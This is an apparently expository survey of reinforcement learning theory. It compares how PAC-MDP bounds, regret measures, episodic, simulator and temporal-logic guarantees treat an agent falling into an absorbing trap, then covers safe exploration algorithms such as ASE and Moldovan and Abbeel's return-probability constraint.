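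The proof resembles the argument from World 2. Suppose the agent tries some course of action only n times. Some computable environment matches the true one up to that point, but there one more try leads to maximal reward forever. An agent that stopped after n tries would not be optimal in that environment, so to be optimal the agent must try everything infinitely often in every kind of situation that keeps recurring. If each try has at least some fixed chance of destroying the agent, one of them eventually will. For weakly asymptotically optimal agents, Cohen and colleagues prove a similar result about opportunities that recur with some minimum frequency.

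World 1 satisfies the no-heaven assumption, since the agent's scaled value there is at most 0.8. An agent at Home can enter Pit at any step, so a strongly asymptotically optimal agent enters Pit with probability 1. The finite-sample argument gives a slightly lower probability, 1−δ, but it also bounds how long this takes and requires only one alternative world with two states.

The two standards differ more when the danger is small. Suppose b instead gives 0 and returns the agent to Home, except for a one-in-a-billion chance of dropping it into Pit. As with the risky action earlier, R-max has an 82% chance of surviving its 200 million tries of b, and it then stops trying b because a is better. An asymptotically optimal agent can't stop, because some computable environment would reward the next try, so it eventually falls into Pit with probability 1.

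### When can the learner leave b alone?

The two-world argument depends on how much better the untried action b could be than a. If the best state that b might lead to gives a reward of r per step, b is worth 99r. The cautious agent's shortfall is then 99r − 80, which exceeds 1 only if r is above about 0.818. A learner that knows in advance that no state gives that much reward, and that b itself gives none, can stay at Home without making errors. Its guarantee then covers only the MDPs it considers possible, rather than every finite MDP.

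The lower starting values that R-max may use can express this kind of knowledge. Strehl and colleagues call them an admissible heuristic and prove a version of the R-max bound that counts only pairs whose starting value is at least V*(s) − ε. With the starting value of 50 considered earlier, this bound doesn't count b in World 1, because 50 is below V*(Home) − ε, which is 79. But a starting value of 50 is admissible only in World 1. In World 2, b is worth 99, so the same agent would stay at Home and make an error at every step.

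A heuristic that is only somewhat informative does not protect the agent. If b starts at 85, the agent values a at 0.8 + 0.99 × 85 = 84.95 after m tries, which is less than 85, so it plays b. The starting value must be below 80 to keep the agent at Home, and any such value already rules out World 2.

A low discount factor also makes b less attractive. World 2's prize arrives one step late, so b is better than a only if γ is above 0.8, and better by more than 1 only if γ is above 0.9. However, a PAC-MDP guarantee also covers a world in which b gives a reward of 1 immediately and at every later step. The cautious agent's shortfall there is 0.2/(1−γ), which exceeds 1 whenever γ is above 0.8. At γ = 0.8 the learner can safely ignore b, but Home is then worth only 4, so Pit is not a great threat.

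The tolerance ε has a similar effect. If ε is 19 or more, an agent that always plays a makes no errors in World 2. In the variant where b gives its reward immediately, the threshold is 20. An algorithm receives ε as an input, so it may avoid b at ε = 20 but must play it at ε = 1.

All these cases follow from one condition. Without prior knowledge, a learner can leave an action untried only if it already achieves a value within ε of the highest that any MDP allows. If action a gave a reward of 0.995, always playing it would be worth 99.5 out of a possible 100, which is within ε = 1 of optimal whatever the untried actions do. The no-heaven assumption in the asymptotic optimality theorem likewise excludes agents that are already doing so well that they have no reason to keep exploring.

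### Is optimism to blame?

R-max plays b because it is optimistic, so one might blame optimism for the agent falling into the trap. *Bayesian Reinforcement Learning* (2016) gives the usual argument for optimism, which is that even a wrong optimistic model yields valuable information. In World 1, the agent gets that information too late to use it. Plaut (2025) argues in *Learning When Not to Learn* that optimism in effect assumes that later gains can make up for early mistakes. Where they cannot, Plaut recommends pessimism, which means preferring inaction to a risky action when the evidence is insufficient.

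Replacing optimism with another method of exploration would not keep a PAC-MDP learner out of Pit, because the two-world argument applies however the algorithm chooses its actions. For example, MERL, an algorithm by Lattimore and colleagues, receives a list of N possible environments, which need not be MDPs, and has a proven limit on its errors without assuming ergodicity. It explores by following the policy whose value differs most between the remaining environments. If the list contains only Worlds 1 and 2, MERL plays b on its first step, because the largest difference is in the value of playing b, which is 0 in one world and about 99 in the other.

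Optimism is one way to meet the requirement of near-optimal behavior in every possible world. *Optimistic Agents are Asymptotically Optimal* (2012), by Sunehag and Hutter, proves that optimism also succeeds for finite classes of arbitrary environments. A pessimistic agent that stays at Home does not meet the requirement, so the requirement is the source of the problem.

Cohen and colleagues use a childhood memory to illustrate how unreasonable the demand can be. One of them used to wonder whether he would fly if he jumped from high enough. It bothered him that he might be missing out on something enormous, but he thought it unlikely and never jumped, which was the wrong choice by the standard of asymptotic optimality.

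A PAC-MDP learner can't use knowledge about falling objects to dismiss the idea, as most people would. Its guarantee covers every finite MDP, and whatever it has observed about other actions, some finite MDP fits those observations and has b leading to Summit. Even if every other unfamiliar action has turned out badly, the learner has to treat the outcome of b as unknown until it plays b.

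## Do other performance measures notice the trap?

The agent that plays b first in Home and Pit makes one error by Kakade's count. Other measures of the same run give a loss of 0.8 points, 80 points, or 0.8 points per step forever. The scores differ mainly because the measures start the optimal policy from different states when comparing it with the agent.

### Regret from the start

Regret is the reward an optimal policy would have collected from the start, minus the reward the learner collected. In Home and Pit, the optimal policy collects 0.8 per step and the fallen agent collects nothing, so its regret after T steps is 0.8T. Unlike the error count, regret keeps growing as long as the agent stays in Pit.

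Jaksch, Ortner and Auer (2010), in *Near-optimal Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning*, define regret as

Tρ* − (r₁ + r₂ + … + r_T)

where ρ* is the highest long-run average reward that any policy achieves. Their algorithm UCRL2 plans for the most rewarding MDP that is consistent with its data so far. With probability at least 1−δ, its regret is at most 34DS√(AT log(T/δ)), where D is the diameter.

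"Near-optimal Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning" says that a finite diameter D "seems necessary" for interesting regret bounds, because exploration may take the learner into a "bad part" of the MDP, from which it may need up to D steps to return. Suppose one action in Pit had a 1 in 5 chance of leading back to Home. The diameter would be 5, and the agent would lose 4.8 points per fall on average, 0.8 for the fall itself and 4 for the steps in Pit. With δ = 0.05, UCRL2's regret bound would be about 74 million after a billion steps, or 0.074 per step, and the per-step bound would keep shrinking. In the original Pit, D is infinite, so the bound guarantees nothing. No other algorithm can guarantee that its regret per step shrinks to zero in both worlds. An agent that plays a for n of its T steps before playing b has a regret of 0.8(T − n) in World 1 and at least 0.2n in World 2. Whatever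 n is, one of these is at least 0.16T.

Later regret bounds replace the diameter with a smaller quantity. *Optimal Variance-Dependent Regret Bounds for Infinite-Horizon MDPs* (Zamir, Zurek and Chen, 2026) describes it as the largest gap in cumulative reward between any two starting states. These bounds need only a weakly communicating MDP, in which all states are reachable from one another except some that the agent eventually leaves for good under every policy. Home and Pit is not weakly communicating, because an agent can stay at Home forever. The worn-out helicopter is weakly communicating, but its best long-run average reward is 0, so this regret formula, like E3's average-reward guarantee, does not penalize an early crash. This cannot happen when the diameter D is finite, because Tρ* then differs from the best expected total reward by at most order D.

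Jaksch and colleagues also compare their result with the PAC bounds for E3 and R-max. Those bounds grow as 1/ε³, so they translate into regret of order T^(2/3) at best, compared with √T for UCRL2. Both algorithms also take the mixing time as an input, which can be about D/ε even when the diameter is only D. An agent that instead tries larger and larger guesses for the mixing time has no rule for when to stop, and the PAC bounds become exponential in the true mixing time.

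Jaksch and colleagues also point out a difference in benchmarks. Strehl and Littman compare the learner with an optimal policy along the learner's own trajectory, whereas Jaksch and colleagues let the optimal policy follow its own trajectory. They give the example of γ = 0, where an agent that always takes the highest immediate reward has no regret in Strehl and Littman's sense, even if it never moves to the states where rewards are higher.

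### Discounted regret

Papers on discounted MDPs also prove "regret" bounds, but most of them use the learner's trajectory. Liu and Su (2020), in *Regret Bounds for Discounted MDPs*, define the γ-regret as the sum over T steps of

(1−γ)V*(sₜ) − rₜ

The factor 1−γ turns a discounted value into an amount per step. At Home, (1−γ)V* is 0.8, and in Pit it is 0. The agent that plays action b first incurs a γ-regret of 0.8 on its first step and none afterwards. An agent that waits once at Home and then plays action a forever has the same γ-regret. An agent that waits forever has a γ-regret of 0.8T.

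Liu and Su chose this measure because of time limits. In their example, a long corridor with negative rewards separates a poor region from a rich one. An agent with too few steps left to cross the corridor has no reason to enter it, yet a comparison with the best long-run average would penalize it for staying in the poor region. Lowering γ gives distant rewards less weight in the benchmark, which suits an agent with limited time.

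Raising γ does not make the fall visible. As γ approaches 1, the benchmark becomes the best long-run average reward from the current state, which is 0.8 at Home and 0 in Pit, so the fallen agent still scores 0.8 in total. According to Liu and Su, existing analyses of average-reward regret all assume at least a weakly communicating MDP. In such an MDP the best average is the same from every state, so the benchmark is the same no matter whose trajectory it follows.

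He, Zhou and Gu (2020), in *Nearly Minimax Optimal Reinforcement Learning for Discounted MDPs*, instead add up the shortfalls themselves:

V*(sₜ) − Vₜ(sₜ)

This is the shortfall used in Kakade's definition, where Vₜ is the value of the learner's policy from step t onward. The agent that plays b first scores 80, and the agent that waits two steps before settling on action a scores about 2.4, while Kakade's count gives each one error. The sum therefore reflects how bad the fall was. But it includes the 80 points only once, so the average per step tends to 0 as the agent stays in Pit.

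The two definitions give different values when the fall comes late. If the agent plays a for many thousands of steps before b, its shortfalls up to the fall add up to about 8,000, or 80 after multiplying by 1−γ. Its γ-regret is still 0.8, because it collects the full 0.8 on every step at Home except the last. Liu and Su prove that the gap between the γ-regret and the rescaled sum never exceeds 1/(1−γ), which is 100 here.

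Jiafan He and colleagues prove that the regret of their algorithm, UCBVI-γ, is of order √(SAT)/(1−γ)^1.5 for large T, and that no algorithm can do much better in the worst case. For two states and two actions at γ = 0.99, this is about 2 million after a million steps, ignoring constants and logarithms, which is about 25,000 times the regret from falling into the trap on the first move. They say that because nothing restarts the agent, it may get stuck in bad states after its first few steps, and neither a bound on this regret nor one on sample complexity then ensures that it learns a good policy. They call this "the fundamental limitation in the online learning of discounted MDPs".

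The two kinds of guarantee share this limitation because both are based on the shortfall at each step. Ma and Lee express regret as the sum of the shortfalls and sample complexity as the number of shortfalls that exceed ε. A bound on one therefore often yields a weaker bound on the other. For example, He and colleagues convert the R-max bound into a bound on discounted regret of order T^(3/4). In Home and Pit, the shortfalls after the fall are all 0, so no such conversion can produce a useful bound on regret measured from the start.

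Recent papers still compare the agent with the optimal value of its current state. *Regret and Sample Complexity of Online Q-Learning via Concentration of Stochastic Approximation* (2026) multiplies He and colleagues' sum by 1−γ and calls the definition standard. Zamir and colleagues use Liu and Su's version. They concede that it may look weaker than comparing the agent with an optimal policy following its own path, but point out that it allows regret to grow more slowly than T without any assumption about which states the agent can reach. Using it does not weaken their results in weakly communicating MDPs, because a bound on γ-regret with γ = 1 − 1/T also gives an optimal bound on average-reward regret.

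In deterministic MDPs, Zamir and colleagues obtain a γ-regret that hardly grows with T. Home and Pit is deterministic, so an agent can satisfy even this strong bound after falling into Pit. The bound also pushes the agent toward Pit. In World 2, where b leads to Summit, (1−γ)V*(Home) is 0.99, so an agent that stays at Home adds 0.19 of γ-regret at every step. An algorithm whose γ-regret grows more slowly than T in every finite MDP must therefore eventually play b in World 2, and so in World 1 too.

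### Learning in episodes

If somebody returns the agent to Home at regular intervals, V* can be taken at the same starting point each time. In the episodic setting of Dann and colleagues, an episode's gap is the amount by which the agent's policy falls short of the optimum. Regret is the sum of the gaps, and PAC bounds limit the number of gaps above ε.

With episodes of H = 100 steps and no discounting, always playing a at Home earns 80 per episode and playing b first earns 0. The agent therefore has a gap of 80 in every episode where it plays b first, until it learns not to. Being stuck in Pit no longer keeps this loss from being counted. The reset also removes the dilemma of Worlds 1 and 2, since the agent can use one episode to find out where b leads and apply the answer in the next.

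A fall loses the agent at most the reward from the rest of the episode. An agent that plays a for 99 steps and b on the last one earns 79.2, so its gap is 0.8. At ε = 1, it can end every episode in Pit without making an error, which for a robot helicopter would mean crashing at the end of every flight.

Dann and colleagues' stricter standard, Uniform-PAC, rules out such habits in the long run. It requires that, with probability at least 1−δ, the number of gaps above ε stay below a polynomial in S, A, H, 1/ε and log(1/δ) for every ε at once. With high probability, the gaps then tend to 0, so the agent must eventually stop jumping into Pit even on the last step. By contrast, an ordinary PAC bound allows a small gap in every episode, and a regret bound allows infinitely many large gaps if they become rare enough. Dann and colleagues point out that a medical learner with optimal regret could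 still give the worst possible treatment to infinitely many patients.

Uniform-PAC also yields a regret bound of order √T that holds with high probability. For expected regret, however, Dann and colleagues prove that no algorithm can combine a finite PAC bound for small ε with regret that always grows more slowly than T. Their reasoning resembles the two-world argument. An agent that stops trying an action after finitely many attempts has some chance of also doing so in another environment where that action is best.

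The UBEV algorithm is Uniform-PAC, but its bound on the number of bad episodes is large. For two states, two actions, H = 100 and ε = 1, the bound is about 800 million episodes, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors, and the agent could fall into Pit in every one of them.

The uniform requirement would not help without resets, because the agent that plays b first makes only one error, however small ε is. The fall counts again only because resets return the agent to Home.

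Theorists know more about the episodic problem than about learning in one run. *Statistical and Algorithmic Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes the episodic problem as solved even when data are very scarce, but the discounted problem as not fully settled. He et al. attribute part of the difficulty to the single trajectory, where any two states or actions depend on each other.

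### Sampling any state at will

A generative model, or simulator, gives the learner more freedom than a reset. In the setting described by *A View of the Certainty-Equivalence Method for PAC RL* (Kalyanakrishnan, Shah and Guguloth, 2025), the learner chooses any state and action and receives a sample of the reward and next state. When it has enough samples, it stops and outputs a policy. With probability at least 1−δ, this policy's value must be within ε of V* from every state.

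A policy that plays b at Home is 80 points short there, so it fails, and acting optimally in Pit cannot make up for this. But a learner that tries b during training uses up only one query. It can query b, see that it leads to Pit, query Pit, and then go back to querying Home, so it could even learn the values of two separate pits.

Kalyanakrishnan and colleagues analyze the simplest such learner, which samples every state-action pair equally often, estimates the transition probabilities and computes an optimal policy for the estimated MDP. If δ is small enough, the number of samples it needs is of order SA/((1−γ)³ε²) times a logarithm of 1/δ. For two states, two actions, γ = 0.99 and ε = 1, the expression without the logarithm is 4 million, or a million samples per pair. The leading term of the error bound for EUBRL is also 4 million, but those are steps on which an agent acts badly in its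 only run. The sampling learner can simulate a million transitions into Pit and still return a policy that never goes there.

The contrast is sharpest for average reward. Zurek and Chen (2024), in *Span-Based Optimal Sample Complexity for Weakly Communicating and General Average Reward MDPs*, observe that low regret is "trivially impossible" for an online learner in general MDPs because it may get trapped in low-reward states. They therefore assume a simulator, and traps then affect how many samples the learner needs.

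In their example, the agent starts in a state with two actions. The safe action gives a reward of 0.5 per step forever. The risky action gives 1 per step, but each time it has a small chance of leading to a state where the reward is 0 forever. In the long run, always taking the safe action averages 0.5 per step, while always taking the risky one averages 0. If the chance of falling into the zero-reward state is 1 in 1,000, a learner needs about 3,000 samples of the risky action to have a 95% chance of seeing even one fall. Until it sees one, it has no evidence that the risky action is worse.

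Zurek and Chen measure this difficulty by B, the longest expected time that any fixed policy spends in transient states before it settles into a recurrent class. Here B is 1,000. They prove that a learner needs on the order of SA(B + H)/ε² samples, where H is now the gap in cumulative reward between starting states under an optimal policy, and ε is the permitted loss in average reward. A lower bound matches this up to logarithmic factors. In Home and Pit, B is only 1, because an agent that chooses b falls at once. Every online learner fails on this trap, but it is among the easiest for a learner with a simulator, because the hard traps for that learner are those that an agent takes a long time to fall into.

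Such traps also affect the choice of discount factor. At γ = 0.99, always taking the risky action is worth about 91 and always taking the safe one is worth 50, so the risky action is optimal. The safe action becomes optimal only when the effective horizon 1/(1−γ) exceeds 1,001 steps. A learner that solves a discounted problem to maximize average reward therefore needs an effective horizon long enough to account for the fall.

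Even an agent that knows the whole MDP has to plan around its traps. Zurek and Chen (2025), in *Faster Fixed-Point Methods for Multichain MDPs*, divide planning into steering toward the best of several "inescapable regions" and doing well inside each region. They call an action "gain-dropping" if it lowers the expected value of the best long-run average that remains achievable. At Home, b is gain-dropping because it lowers this average from 0.8 to 0. No action in Pit is gain-dropping, because the average there is already 0.

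The part of a policy's loss that comes from poor steering is at most the time it spends on such actions multiplied by the largest drop per action. In Home and Pit this bound is 1 × 0.8 = 0.8. In the risky example, the policy takes the risky action 1,000 times on average, and the expected average drops by 0.0005 each time, so the bound is 0.5. In both cases the bound equals the actual loss. Zurek and Chen's accounting includes the drop in the benchmark that Kakade's count leaves out, but it requires knowing the best achievable average from every state. For a planner with a known model, the only effect of a trap is extra computation.

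### Objectives in temporal logic

Some learners try to satisfy a requirement on the whole infinite run instead of maximizing a sum of rewards. Linear temporal logic is a formal language for such requirements, such as "always stay at Home" or "visit both of these states again and again". The value of a policy is the probability that its run satisfies the requirement. Under "always stay at Home", a policy that plays b first has value 0 and the policy "always a" has value 1, so falling into the trap produces the largest possible shortfall.

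Perez, Somenzi and Trivedi (2023), in *A PAC Learning Algorithm for LTL and Omega-Regular Objectives in MDPs*, adapt R-max to these requirements. Their algorithm, ω-PAC, treats each unknown state-action pair as if it led to certain success. It repeatedly computes a policy, follows it for T steps and updates its model. The theorem measures the policy from the initial state, so falling into a trap does not lower the benchmark, but the agent also returns to that state at the start of every round.

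A reset alone is not enough for a PAC guarantee here. Suppose one action keeps the agent where it should stay, and another looks the same but has a one-in-a-million chance of moving it away. Always choosing the second action violates the requirement with probability 1, but the learner will typically need about a million tries to see the agent leave. The smaller the chance, the more tries it needs, so no bound that depends only on S, A, ε and δ can hold. PAC-MDP bounds avoid this problem through discounting.

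Perez and colleagues therefore give the algorithm the recurrence time T, which is long enough that an agent following any fixed policy has probability at least 1−ε of visiting every state of some recurrent class twice within that time. The run so far then shows where the agent would stay if it continued forever.

To test what ω-PAC finally learns, Perez and colleagues run it on a small grid with a trap cell that no action leads out of. The agent has to visit two other cells repeatedly, and its moves are partly random. With T = 19, ε = 0.05 and δ = 0.1, the program took about 40 minutes and found an optimal policy in every run they observed. Their formula requires about 71 million tries before a state-action pair becomes known. If an action has a 40% chance of leading into the trap, the agent can land there nearly 29 million times while learning about that one action, returning to the start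 within 19 steps each time.

More recent work still includes the reset. In *Reinforcement Learning for Reachability*, Palasamudram, Svoboda and colleagues (2026) study the goal of reaching a target state. Other temporal-logic objectives can be reduced to this one. At each iteration, the learner either takes a step in a simulator or resets it, and outputs its current best policy. A PAC guarantee is possible if the smallest nonzero transition probability is known. It usually isn't, so the algorithm guesses 1/2ᵏ in stage k and reduces its error tolerance and permitted chance of failure at the same rate. If the true minimum is 1 in 1,000, the guess is low enough from stage 10 on. Eventually the tolerance is also smaller than the gap between the best policies and the next best, and with probability 1 the learner outputs only optimal policies from some stage on.

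A trap causes a computational problem here as well. The planner starts with an upper estimate of 1 for the chance of reaching the target from any state, and lowers it based on the states that can come next. In a group of states where the agent can circulate forever, the estimates keep each other from falling. Pit's only successor is itself, so its estimate would stay at 1. Palasamudram and colleagues avoid this by merging each such group into a single state.

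### What each measure gives up

Worlds 1 and 2 show that no measure can have all three desirable properties: reflecting the full loss from a fall, being attainable in every finite MDP without prior knowledge, and applying to an agent with only one life.

Regret from the start includes the loss from falling into a trap, but it can't be kept low in general when traps are avoidable, so its theorems have to assume there are no such traps. A Bayesian criterion can also include this loss, but it requires a prior. PAC-MDP bounds, average loss and discounted regret apply to a single life in any finite MDP, but their benchmark drops when the agent falls into a trap. Episodic bounds, generative-model bounds and ω-PAC keep the benchmark at the start and are attainable in environments with traps, but only for a learner that can leave a trap by reset or simulation. They are the right choice for training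 in a faithful simulator, but they tell us little about an agent that has to learn in the environment where it can be destroyed.

The table gives the score of an agent that plays b on its first step, with γ = 0.99 and ε = 1.

| Measure | Comparison | Score | What the guarantee needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| PAC-MDP errors (Kakade) | V* at the current state; counts shortfalls above ε | 1 error | Any finite MDP |
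| Average loss (Strehl and Littman) | V* at the current state; averages over T steps | 80/T | Any finite MDP |
| γ-regret (Liu and Su) | Sum of (1−γ)V*(sₜ) − rₜ | 0.8 | Any finite MDP |
| Discounted regret (He and colleagues) | Sum of V*(sₜ) − Vₜ(sₜ) | 80 | Any finite MDP |
| Regret from the start (Jaksch and colleagues) | Tρ* from Home minus reward collected | 0.8T | Finite diameter |
| Episodic PAC and Uniform-PAC (Dann and colleagues) | Best expected reward from the episode's start | 80 for each 100-step episode with such a fall | A reset after every episode |
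| Generative-model PAC (Kalyanakrishnan and colleagues) | V* from every state, for the final policy only | 80 short if the final policy plays b; 0 if it plays a | Samples from any state and action |
| ω-PAC, "always stay at Home" (Perez and colleagues) | Best probability of success from the initial state | 1 short, the maximum | Resets and a known recurrence time |

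## What must be assumed to promise that a learner avoids traps?

A learner at Home that has to act near-optimally in every finite MDP must play b, whether b leads to Pit or to Summit. Anyone who wants to promise that the learner stays out of Pit has to measure success differently, rule out some MDPs, or give the learner information it does not have to collect by acting.

*Provably Safe PAC-MDP Exploration Using Analogies*, a 2021 paper by Roderick, Nagarajan and Kolter, does all of these. It keeps Kakade's count of bad steps from the guarantees discussed so far and adds a condition about safety.

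### Safe-PAC-MDP

The learner in this setting knows the reward for every action in every state before it starts, but not where the actions lead. Rewards lie between −1 and 1, and a negative reward marks an action as dangerous. An action with a nonnegative reward can still lead to a state where every action is dangerous. For example, a tightrope walker may receive a reward of 0 when losing balance and a negative reward only during the fall.

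An algorithm is Safe-PAC-MDP if, with probability at least 1−δ, both of these conditions hold:

- The learner never takes a dangerous action at any step of an endless run.
- The number of steps on which V^𝒜ₜ(sₜ) < V^safe(sₜ) − ε stays below a polynomial, where V^safe is the value of the best safe policy.

The polynomial may depend on the usual quantities and on two new ones, a travel time and a smallest transition probability. The inequality printed in the paper is reversed and would limit the number of good steps, but the proof limits the number of bad ones.

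The first condition is strict because it covers the whole run. A learner that is 99.9999% safe at each step has a 37% chance of getting through a million steps safely, and in an endless run it will almost surely fail.

Like Kakade's definition, the second condition does not rule out a fall into a trap. Only the first condition can, and whether it does depends on how the designer sets the rewards. In the original Home and Pit MDP, the actions in Pit give a reward of 0, which is not negative. An agent that plays b first therefore takes no dangerous action and makes one error, so it meets both conditions. To forbid the fall, the designer has to give the actions in Pit a negative reward, so the definition protects the agent only from traps that have been marked in this way.

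### Five assumptions

A learner can know the rewards without knowing where b leads. Suppose an MDP contains Home, Pit and Summit, and the learner knows that Pit is dangerous and that Summit gives 1 per step. If it doesn't know whether b leads to Pit or Summit, it faces the same dilemma as before.

Roderick and colleagues first lower the benchmark to the best policy that uses only safe actions. An action is safe if, once it is taken, some policy can return the learner to its starting region with probability 1 and without any negative reward. Neither Pit nor Summit has a way back, so b is unsafe in both worlds, and the best safe policy at Home is to play a forever. By this benchmark, a cautious learner makes no errors even if b leads to Summit. The ordinary count would include an error at every step in that case, because the learner falls 19 points short of the optimal policy.

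With this benchmark in place, they make five assumptions. The learner starts in a set of state-action pairs that somebody has already judged safe. Without such a set, nobody could promise that even the first step is safe. No action in the set leads out of it, and the learner can get from any of the set's states to any other, so the learner can move around and gather data. In the Home example, the set contains only action a at Home. The algorithm does not check the initial set, so a single unsafe pair in it can lead the learner into a trap.

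The whole safe region must also be communicating. The learner can already return to the start after any action in the region, so this adds only that it can reach the whole region from the start.

The third assumption is that, within any communicating set, the learner can reach any state with probability at least 1/2 in a number of steps polynomial in the numbers of states and actions. R-max learns about an action by trying it on the spot, but a safe learner may have to travel to a harmless substitute, practice there and return. If each trip took exponentially long, the number of bad steps could be exponential too.

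Roderick and colleagues regard violations as rare in practice. Their example of one is a row of cells where every action moves the agent forward or back with equal probability. They say crossing the row takes exponentially long, but the time grows only with the square of the distance. If a wall stops the agent from going back past its starting cell, reaching a cell 20 steps away takes 420 steps on average. The time does grow exponentially when the agent is more likely to move back than forward. If it moves back three times out of four, the same trip takes about 10 billion steps.

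Fourth, the learner knows a number τ such that every transition has a probability of either 0 or at least τ. This lets it conclude from a finite sample that something cannot happen. If τ = 0.01, for example, trying an action 459 times in the same state leaves less than a 1% chance of missing a given possible outcome. Without such a bound, the action might cause an accident once in a billion tries. The learner would then probably see no accident, judge the action safe and perhaps repeat it until the accident happens. A learner that must stay safe forever cannot ignore so small a risk, although R-max can.

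The last assumption concerns analogies, which let the learner find out about an action without trying it. The authors use the example of Philippe Petit, who walked a tightrope between two tall buildings in 1974. A sensible walker practices first on a similar rope a few feet off the ground. The learner receives a function α that matches the possible outcomes of one action to those of another, and a distance Δ that limits how much their probabilities differ:

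Σ |T(s, a, s′) − T(s̃, ã, α(s′))| ≤ Δ

Here T(s, a, s′) is the probability that action a in state s leads to s′, and the sum runs over all next states s′. Δ is 0 for the same action at the same point on the two ropes.

These analogies have to cover the way back. For any safe set the learner has built so far and any safe action that leads out of it, there must be a return path on which every step has a substitute in the set at a distance of at most τ/4. If the learner has estimated the substitute's probabilities to within another τ/4, its total error for the untried action is at most τ/2. Every possible outcome has a probability of at least τ, so the learner can tell which outcomes are possible without trying the action.

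The learner's safety depends on only some parts of the five assumptions. It can fall into a trap if the initial set contains a hidden danger, if τ is too high or if an analogy is false. If it cannot reach part of the safe region, if travel is slow or if substitutes are missing, it stays safe but may act badly for a very long time or forever.

### Safe islands

The analyses of E3, R-max and Delayed Q-learning do not require the learner to have a way back. Roderick and colleagues' analysis does, and they explain why in an appendix. They consider a learner that enters a "safe island", a region where it can avoid danger but from which it knows no safe route back. The island is a true one if no such route exists, and a false one if a route exists but the learner has not established that it is safe.

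Suppose a learner on an island earns 0.1 per step, the most it can earn there, which is worth 10 at γ = 0.99. If there is no way off, the best safe policy from there is also worth 10, and the learner makes no errors. If there is a safe bridge to Home that gives no reward for one step, the best safe policy is worth 0.99 × 80 = 79.2. The learner then falls 69.2 short of the best safe policy at every step, although it receives the same rewards. It is not allowed to cross the bridge until it has evidence that crossing is safe, and a small island may have nothing similar to practice on.

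R-max would try the bridge. If it reached Home, that would correct its error. If it fell into a pit, the benchmark would drop too, because PAC-MDP compares the learner with the optimal policy from its current state. For an ordinary PAC-MDP learner, then, either trying the exits gets it out of a region or staying there doesn't count as a mistake. Banning dangerous actions creates a third case, in which an exit exists but the learner must not test it. A safe learner therefore has to establish a return path before it enters a region.

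The same reasoning explains why the benchmark excludes Summit. If the best safe policy could move to a true island, the learner would sometimes have to move there too. It would first have to check every possible route back to make sure the island wasn't a false one. The paper says an exhaustive algorithm could do this in theory, but would be too demanding for many practical problems. Its learner therefore gives up every reward that requires leaving for good.

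### How the algorithm explores

Their algorithm, Analogous Safe-state Exploration (ASE), builds on model-based interval estimation (MBIE), a PAC-MDP algorithm by Strehl and Littman. MBIE follows the best policy for the most favorable MDP that is consistent with its data. ASE computes such a policy too, but checks it before acting:

1. It lists every state-action pair that the optimistic policy might visit. If all of them are in the current safe set, it follows the policy.
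2. If the policy leaves the safe set, ASE looks at the actions where it would do so. From each, it searches outward for possible return paths.
3. For steps on those paths that it does not yet understand well enough, it finds substitutes inside the safe set and goes to try them.
4. It applies what it learns to all analogous pairs. It adds new pairs to the safe set if it knows all their possible outcomes, none of them has a negative reward, the learner can reach them and return, and none can lead outside the enlarged set.
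5. If no useful substitute is left to try, it marks the action that leads out as unsafe and plans again without it.

At Home, ASE stops at the last step. Action b has no substitute, so the learner marks it as unsafe and plays a from then on. It does this even if Pit gives a reward of 0, because ASE requires a way back whether or not anyone has marked Pit as dangerous.

Leaving out constants and logarithms, the bound on the number of bad steps is

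SAmH / (ε(1−γ)), with m = S / min(τ, ε(1−γ)², 1/H²)²

where H is the longer of the travel time and the horizon 1/(1−γ). For two states, two actions, γ = 0.99 and ε = 1, this is 8 × 10¹², the same as for R-max, as long as the travel time is at most 100 and τ is at least 0.0001. A travel time of 1,000 would multiply it by 100,000. With the shorter travel time, lowering τ to one in a million would multiply it by 10,000. The authors do not intend the bound to be tight, and it does not reflect the time that ASE saves by exploring only where the optimistic policy wants to go.

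### How often did the other learners fail?

Roderick and colleagues test ASE in two simulated environments, with five trials for each algorithm. The first is a grid with a seven-by-seven island, surrounded by a line of dangerous cells, between four smaller islands. The agent can jump over the line, but 60% of its moves slip to one side. The second is a platform game in which the agent has to jump between three islands. It jumps highest from concrete and lowest from sand, and its jumps from ice are less reliable. In both environments, the initial safe set contains actions on the first island that are certain to keep the agent there.

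"Provably Safe PAC-MDP Exploration Using Analogies" compares ASE with MBIE, R-max and ε-greedy, which takes a random action with some probability and otherwise takes the action that looks best. All three of these methods could also use the analogies. The table gives the average number of dangerous states each algorithm entered.

| Algorithm | Grid | Platform game |
|---|---|---|
| MBIE | 85 | 83 |
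| R-max | 5,016 | 542 |
| ε-greedy | 915 | 768 |
| ASE and the other safe learners | 0 | 0 |

The other safe learners were versions of R-max and ε-greedy restricted to actions in the safe set, and a version of ASE that expanded the set in every direction. ASE took far fewer suboptimal actions than any of them. The counts use the per-action measure that Szita and Szepesvári mention, with a tolerance of 0.01, rather than the count in the theorem.

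A dangerous state ends the episode in both environments, so an agent that enters 5,016 of them must start again about 5,000 times. The figures for the unsafe algorithms count failures across many episodes, whereas the theorem for ASE covers a single run without resets. Without resets, each of those algorithms would have failed once and learned nothing more. The zeros support the theorem, but the grid is a favorable test because moves work the same way everywhere in it and the analogies are true by construction.

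### Keeping a way home open

Moldovan and Abbeel also define safety by the possibility of return, but they don't require certainty. Their learner starts with a belief, which assigns probabilities to possible MDPs. It may follow an exploration policy only if a return policy, started at a random time, would bring it home with at least a chosen probability, called the safety level.

The learner must be able to identify a single return policy that works in every MDP it considers possible. Suppose it considers two MDPs possible and is sure that a way back exists, but the route goes through an upper state in one MDP and a lower state in the other. If the learner cannot tell the two MDPs apart, it does not know which route to take, even though it knows that one exists.

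Deciding whether any policy satisfies the constraint is NP-hard in general, so probably no efficient method exists. Moldovan and Abbeel therefore impose a stricter condition that a computer can check quickly. In one of their grid worlds, a move is safe with probability 0.8, but the stricter condition doubles the estimated risk from 0.2 to 0.4, so the learner makes the move only if the required safety level is 0.6 or lower.

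Each square in these grids has a height from 1 to 5. The agent can move down any number of levels but can climb only one at a time, and it sees the heights of neighboring squares. An adapted version of R-max, which prefers moves that reveal more unknown squares, goes down into places it cannot climb out of. The safe learner avoids irreversible moves and uncovers the whole map. In randomly generated grids, the safety constraint increases the share of squares explored.

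The second experiment simulates a rover on a two-by-one-kilometer area of Mars. The rover can go down slopes of up to 45 degrees but climb only 5 degrees. Moldovan and Abbeel measure what it learns in 15,000 steps by how much it reduces the entropy, or uncertainty, of its height map. Without a safety constraint, the rover soon gets stuck in a crater, and the reduction is 3,214. The reduction is 7,680 at a safety level of 0.98, 12,660 at 0.90, and 35,975 at 0.70. A level of 1 would prevent the rover from exploring at all.

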